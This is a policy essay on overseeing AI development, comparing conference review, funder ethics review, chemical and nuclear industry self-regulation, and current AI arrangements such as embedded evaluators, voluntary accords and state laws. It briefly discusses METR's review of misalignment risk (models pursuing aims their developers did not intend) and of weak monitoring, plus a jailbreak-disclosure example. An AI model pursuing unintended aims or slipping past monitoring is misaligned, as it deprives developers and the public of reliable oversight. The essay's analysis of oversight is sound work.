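Asking researchers to withhold dangerous work would do nothing about results that are already public. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all let authors post their papers online before or during review, and ICLR's own review process makes submissions public. For the 2027 conference, ICLR authors had to submit by 16 September 2026 and would see their reviews on 29 October. Papers withdrawn after the deadline stay on the public site, and the authors cannot delete them. If a reviewer pointed out in November that a paper contained instructions for causing serious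 harm, the paper would stay online under ICLR's ordinary rules.

Rejecting papers can still deter unethical research. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a set of interviews about ethics at computer security conferences, a former programme chair argued that if conferences never reject anyone for unethical behaviour, people inclined to it have no incentive to stop. Most interviewees thought conferences should refuse even very important results if researchers had obtained them unethically. Rejection works best as a deterrent when the harm occurs during the research, such as experimenting on people without their consent, because a researcher can foresee the objection and has a safer way to do the study. If the danger lies in the result, the researcher may not know about it until the work is finished.

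### Review before the money arrives

Medical journals got researchers to register trials by requiring registration before the first patient enrolled. A funder can likewise set requirements before risky research begins. Withholding a grant is a stronger penalty than refusing to publish a paper, because the work may never happen without the grant.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires AI researchers who want money from a participating programme to identify the risks their project poses to society and explain how its design will reduce them (Srikumar and colleagues, 2022, *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*). A panel of academics from several disciplines comments and may ask for changes. The university releases the money only when the review is complete. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who set up the review, argue in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial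 Intelligence Research* (2021) that conferences ask for ethical reflection only after researchers have chosen their data, models and methods of evaluation.

They surveyed researchers after the first year. All who answered were willing to go through it again, and 58% said that it had influenced the design of their project. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17% at ICLR, because Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the published work, whereas the Stanford researchers were describing their own conduct to colleagues who ran the scheme, and "influenced" could mean a small change. The Stanford sample was also so small that the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Early review very likely does change more projects, because a plan is easy to change, but nobody has yet compared the finished research with similar projects that had no review.

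After the bird flu dispute, the US government introduced a similar review. From 2013, its health department's agencies could fund proposals to make H5N1 more transmissible only if the department reviewed and approved them. Researchers had to show, among other things, that no safer method would answer the question and that the resulting virus could evolve naturally. Gerald Epstein calls the second condition the most important because it rules out creating a disease that would otherwise be very unlikely to exist. But this policy and its successors up to 2024 covered only government-funded research. A scheme like Stanford's would likewise not cover a company that trains AI models with its investors' money.

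### The case against gatekeeping

Some researchers think venues should not hold back dangerous work, because defenders need it more than attackers do. A study from the GPT-2 period, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), supports them. Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and found that the best existing detectors could tell its articles from real ones 73% of the time, while a detector built from Grover could do so 92% of the time. They concluded that releasing such models would help people defend against them. Rappert found similar arguments in biology, where both security officials and scientific societies often warned that restricting the exchange of information could make everyone less safe.

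Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on how easily defenders can use what they learn. Suppose that a researcher finds a way round a chatbot's safeguards, that the company needs a month to fix it, and that criminals would take six months to discover it themselves. The researcher should tell the company at once and publish after a month. Computer security researchers commonly do this, and NeurIPS asks its authors to do the same. But a vaccine against a new flu virus takes much longer than a month to make and distribute, and no software patch can stop people from believing fake videos. In such cases publication may help attackers first, even after a short delay.

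The critics' argument therefore works against permanent secrecy and blanket rules, but it is weak against a delay with a fixed end. It is even weaker against the existing disclosure rules, which take most authors an hour or two to follow and have stopped only a handful of papers.

The critics' stronger argument is that rules on withholding work burden academics more than companies. A conference can restrain only those who submit to it, and academics depend on publication far more than companies do. If NeurIPS made a university group hold back a powerful training method for six months, a company that had discovered the same method could keep using it in secret. The academics would lose the credit, and outside safety researchers would not have the method while the company built its next model with it.

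## Binding AI developers through industry associations

A conference can do little to a company that publishes its own results, but the company's rivals may be able to do more by forming an association, agreeing on safety rules and threatening to expel members that break them. Two American industries tried this after disasters. Chemical manufacturers adopted a long code of conduct and expelled nobody. Nuclear power companies set up an institute that inspects their plants, grades them and shares the results with their insurer. The leading AI developers also have an association, but so far it has even less power over its members than the chemical manufacturers' association had.

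### Responsible Care

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most Americans did not distinguish one from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the country's chemicals, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

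The programme had ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning its factory or, in theory, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association results signed by its chief executive. One board member called the association's approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled any.

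King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, and the study used these reports for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

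On this measure, members improved more slowly than other firms by 0.045 standard deviations a year, which would add up to about a quarter of a standard deviation over six years. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. In that comparison they could no longer rule out chance, but the test was weak because few firms had joined or left. They concluded that the programme probably had not helped, and were more cautious about whether it had done harm.

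The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. But after 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members of Responsible Care and only about 2 points among members. Judging the program by the industry's total would therefore credit it with progress that non-members made.

### Why dirtier firms joined

Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to belong to the association. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the companies most eager to join are the ones an association least wants. Membership suggests to customers, judges and neighbours that a company is careful, which benefits careless companies most. They benefit only while outsiders cannot easily tell them from the careful members.

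Companies can also adopt the code and then do nothing more. Members may pollute more because dirty firms joined or because joining made firms lazy, and the two problems are hard to separate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to separate them with data on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. For example, political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join. That pressure would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme but would not otherwise affect pollution there.

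In a simple comparison, members' plants appeared about 20% more polluting for their number of employees. After the correction, the gap was only 3% to 5%, which suggests that most of it came from dirtier firms joining. The programme's effect could plausibly have been anything from a 2% fall in pollution to a 12% rise. For separate blocks of years, the researchers found rises of 7% to 9%, which is more than the average plant's pollution fell in a year. In a later version of their analysis, with more plants, the rise was about 16%. These estimates vary too much to show how much harm the programme did, but they give little sign that it reduced pollution.

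Responsible Care did change some things that emissions data don't capture. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes a study of 16 mid-sized members. All 16 had begun to check how their transport firms handled chemicals, and nearly all had more contact with people living nearby. Companies seem to have followed the code more readily when it required them to supervise other firms.

### Adding auditors

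The association gradually put more pressure on its members. In 1996 it began naming lagging firms to a board committee, and some reportedly resigned when urged to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the list among them. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, who ran the programme, said the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added compulsory security measures that outsiders would verify. From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

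Certification doesn't seem to have made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants and other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, though accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement.

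The reason may be what the auditors looked at. Nash describes the optional audits that the association offered before certification became compulsory. The auditors would confirm that a company had a written plan for a chemical spill on the road, but would not test whether the plan worked, so they could not catch a bad plan. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

The chemical distributors, who buy from the manufacturers and sell to smaller customers, had a stricter association. It required outside auditors to visit every member and expelled nine companies that refused. It could be this strict because manufacturers had promised under Responsible Care to check their distributors. A distributor without the association's audit faced a separate inspection by each supplier and might lose its supplies altogether. The manufacturers' association offered its members lobbying and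 a better image, but a company could get much of the benefit of both without joining.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards, in addition to obeying the government's. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In a 2011 report on safety in the industry, StoneTurn judged that the institute had in many ways as much leverage over the operators as the government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

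The institute sends teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. In the 1980s the grades ran from 1, the best, to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the institute's president showed the grades to the industry's assembled chief executives, so that each saw how the others had done. A chief executive who might have ignored an inspector's report found it much harder to ignore peers who would all suffer if the worst plant had an accident.

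Grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. In its first 15 years, the institute persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Some members challenged the institute in its first five years, and the industry's senior executives responded by giving it more power, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS.

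The executives who run nuclear companies make up the institute's board, so in principle they could have weakened it. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this arrangement unique: the industry supervises the institute, but has also given it the authority to press individual members to change. The NRC keeps its own legal powers, including the power to close a plant. King and Lenox note that the institute has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

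### Peach Bottom

The institute's best-documented struggle with a member was over Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Zack Pate, the institute's president, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

In December 1984 the institute's inspectors found that the plant was getting worse, and told the chief executive. A year later they gave it a 5. Pate thought the managers' response was defensive, so he wrote to the chief executive and then met him privately. The grade improved to 4 in October 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

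Those reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional. They first told the company's managers, without success, and then the NRC. Witnesses later described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The institute had been warning about poor standards and supervision for more than two years, but its inspectors had not discovered this behavior, presumably because operators stayed awake while inspectors were in the room.

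After the shutdown the company blamed the operators, while the institute blamed head office. In December 1987 the company refused to show the institute its internal investigation until Pate insisted. His letter called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and criticised the company for holding nobody at head office responsible. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the other companies that owned shares in the plant and the head of the NRC. A new chief executive took over later that year, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

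Private pressure on the chief executive failed for over two years, though the case is often told as a success for peer pressure. Pressure from the regulator failed too, including a meeting in November 1986 at which the NRC's chairman complained to the chief executive about the plant. It took whistleblowers and a legal order to close the plant. The institute was more useful afterwards. It knew the company well enough to see that moving the same managers into new jobs would not solve the problem, and it could say so to people with power over the chief executive.

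### How far the nuclear example goes

Rees considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and the industry's record since 1979 is consistent with that. But every American operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island. The evidence that the institute worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not.

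The institute is also secretive. In a presentation, James Ellis, who ran it, listed confidentiality among the things that hold its members to account, along with tough language, numerical grades and insurance rates. Operators may be more honest with an inspector who won't publish what they say, but people living near a plant with a grade of 5 don't know its grade. Pate marked his letter "private and confidential", and outsiders can read it today because the NRC had a copy.

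Government ratings are public but can make a plant look safer than it is. StoneTurn reports that the NRC had put the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in its top category just before serious damage to the plant's reactor was discovered in 2002. About 99% of the NRC's performance indicators were green, the best colour. Some took this as proof of safety, while others suspected that companies had learned how to get green ratings.

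King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list several advantages the nuclear institute had over Responsible Care. It had fewer companies to supervise, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. A utility with a local monopoly loses nothing by telling another how to run a reactor safely. The institute also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the NRC. Most American reactors are of two basic types, so an engineer who knows one plant well can judge another.

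Nuclear companies were also unusually afraid of each other's mistakes. American law makes all reactor owners contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds that plant's own insurance. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear policy, argues that this is why the owners began to police each other, and that a plant outside the institute would be nearly impossible to insure. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for oil companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation and perhaps its survival "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

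AI developers share some of this fear, since a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them. But they compete fiercely, and a smaller accident might send customers to a rival. They also release new models every few months, and nobody has decades of experience running any of them safely.

### What AI developers have agreed to

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. OpenAI's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), limited membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and are willing to take part in the Forum's work. The announcement set no minimum safety standard, gave the Forum no right to inspect its members and described no procedure for expelling them. The Forum supports research and publishes advice on good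 practice. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and threats to them.

An expelled company might lose access to those warnings, but that loss is probably small compared with the rewards of breaking a rule. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by skipping a month of safety tests and selling a model sooner, and that belonging to the Forum is worth $10 million to it. The threat of expulsion would not deter the developer even if the other members were certain to catch it. The other members would also hesitate to expel it, because they would stop receiving its warnings.

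Companies have agreed to more under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

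The January standards will determine whether the Accord's auditors do more than those of Responsible Care, who mainly checked that a management system existed. An auditor who asks only whether a developer has a procedure for stopping a dangerous release will learn much less than one who picks three recent releases and asks who could have stopped them, what those people knew and whether anybody overruled them. It also matters who can read the answers, and the two deadlines do not settle that.

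Because the Accord is voluntary, a company that left would break no law. But it would annoy a government that buys AI and decides which chips companies may export, and this could hurt the company far more than leaving the Forum would. That penalty depends on who is president. An administration that wanted faster progress could ignore a breach, and one with a grudge against a company could exaggerate it.

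### Inspectors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outsiders access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

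OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators are more open than the nuclear institute, whose reports normally stay secret, and METR has criticised a company in public. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought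 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples left out of the public version. Although the redaction was narrow, it means readers cannot fully check that judgment.

METR works inside both companies, so it can compare them, much as the institute's inspectors can compare plants. But it has no equivalent of the institute's other powers, and can't raise a developer's insurance premium or close anything. If a company disliked its reports, the company could presumably end the arrangement, and METR would lose the access that makes its work valuable.

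Embedded inspectors may also grow too friendly with the people they inspect. One person told StoneTurn that the NRC's resident inspectors had to become cosy with the people at their plants or risk being ostracised, and recommended rotating them more often. StoneTurn could not check this, but the same pressure seems likely in an AI company where evaluators and staff share offices, friends and future employers. Rotating METR's six people every year or two would help, though they would take much of their knowledge of the company with them.

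### State laws

American states have begun to make some of these duties compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will manage serious risks. It also protects whistleblowers, who mattered more than inspectors at Peach Bottom. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

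New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours, and the leading developers take in far more. The fine alone would hardly deter them, though they might worry about bad publicity or later penalties.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer can't avoid these audits by leaving an association, so the law doesn't share the main weakness of Responsible Care and the White House Accord. But requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that it will be thorough, and the chemical companies' certificates were also compulsory for members.

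| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who can publish | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself, with optional outside checks | The company | Expulsion, which never happened |
| Nuclear institute | The institute, with staff from other operators | Normally nobody | Dearer insurance, pressure from other chief executives, closure by the NRC |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | The Forum and its members | Losing shared warnings, if it were expelled |
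| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | Not settled by the deadlines announced so far | The government's displeasure |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | METR, with narrow redactions | Public criticism |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Four outside organisations | Each assessor, though OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Public criticism |
| State laws | Independent auditors, in Illinois from 2028 | Developers must publish their safety frameworks | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |

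None of the arrangements for AI combines an inspector who has full access with a penalty that would deter a rich company. Evaluators have that access, and governments can impose penalties, but so far the penalties are small or uncertain.

### The case for a private regulator

Several researchers have proposed ways of joining the two. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested "regulatory markets". The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find the cheapest methods that worked. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the targets.

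Supporters of private regulation mainly argue that governments lack the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI. They say a private regulator can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, and can change a test as soon as a new model makes it useless. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations supports the claim about expertise, since much of its authority came from inspectors who had run reactors themselves. It is weaker evidence for the claim about speed, because it spent more than two years warning the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

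Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a voluntary certification scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

Under Ball's scheme, a developer that lost its certificate would lose valuable protection from lawsuits. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $20 billion lawsuit over a customer's misuse of its model. Protection from that risk is worth an average of $400 million a year, far more than the Forum can offer or take away. But the scheme provides this protection by taking away victims' right to sue the developer, so the public loses something before any developer is penalized. If the certifier were lax, people would get little safety in return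 for that right.

Cristian Trout prefers to keep developers liable and require them to carry insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the precedent of nuclear power to propose that developers of frontier models be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were careless. Insurers would then have a reason to monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and even lobby for stricter rules. A developer refused coverage could not legally operate, which is a much stronger form of exclusion than losing membership in an association.

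Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have data on millions of them. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so an insurer would have to estimate the risk from how a model behaves and how its developer works. That would require inspectors, and METR's reports could help the insurer as the institute's reports help the nuclear insurer. Trout's proposal therefore seems the closest to what made the nuclear institute effective, but it depends on a legislature to impose the liability and require the insurance.

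### The case against

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI board members, argued in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (*The Economist*, 2024) that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. Their argument applies most directly to a company's own board, but an association whose members are all under the same pressure is not much better protected. Many people who work on AI safety inside the companies partly agree. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and co-authors including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called self-regulation an important first step but said that governments would have to make sure companies complied.

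The pressure is worse in a race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled one in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions and the first to finish wins. More teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. So can more knowledge of one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

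This complicates any attempt to copy the nuclear institute's meetings, where chief executives saw each other's grades. A rival's excellent grade could only embarrass a nuclear company, but an AI company that learned how well a rival's new model had done in a test of dangerous abilities would also learn how far ahead the rival was. An AI institute could reduce this risk by sharing grades for precautions, such as security and monitoring, and keeping the results of capability tests to itself.

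A small number of companies makes it easier to reach an agreement but harder to punish anyone for breaking it. The chemical association had around 190 members and could have lost one with little effect. If one of five leading AI developers left, the other four would still be bound by the rule while their rival was free of it, and they might soon abandon it too. They would therefore have a good reason to overlook a breach rather than expel the company. A joint refusal to deal with the company could be a stronger threat than expulsion, but it might break antitrust law.

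Capture is a danger in all the proposals. A developer that can choose its own auditor or private regulator may choose a lenient one, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis paid the agencies that rated their securities. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by taking away licences, so their system needs officials who can tell a good private regulator from a bad one. That is easier than regulating AI directly, but it still takes expertise, which they say governments lack. The government may also be captured. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and most described companies influencing policy by shaping which questions reached the agenda.

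Finally, an association cannot bind companies that don't belong to it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies that have not signed the White House Accord. These companies are only some months behind the leaders. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), stress that a developer cannot take such a model back after release. Expelling the developer then would not stop people from using the model.

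Private rules can still be useful despite this limit. If the most capable models are also the most dangerous, a rule that binds only the leading developers covers the greatest risks first and gives others some months to prepare. Large customers could extend the rule to more developers. Nash's distributors accepted audits because their suppliers insisted on them, and a bank or hospital could likewise refuse to buy AI from a developer without a recent independent audit. A company outside every association would still want those customers, so it would have a reason to be audited. This pressure would not affect a criminal who downloads a model to run at home.
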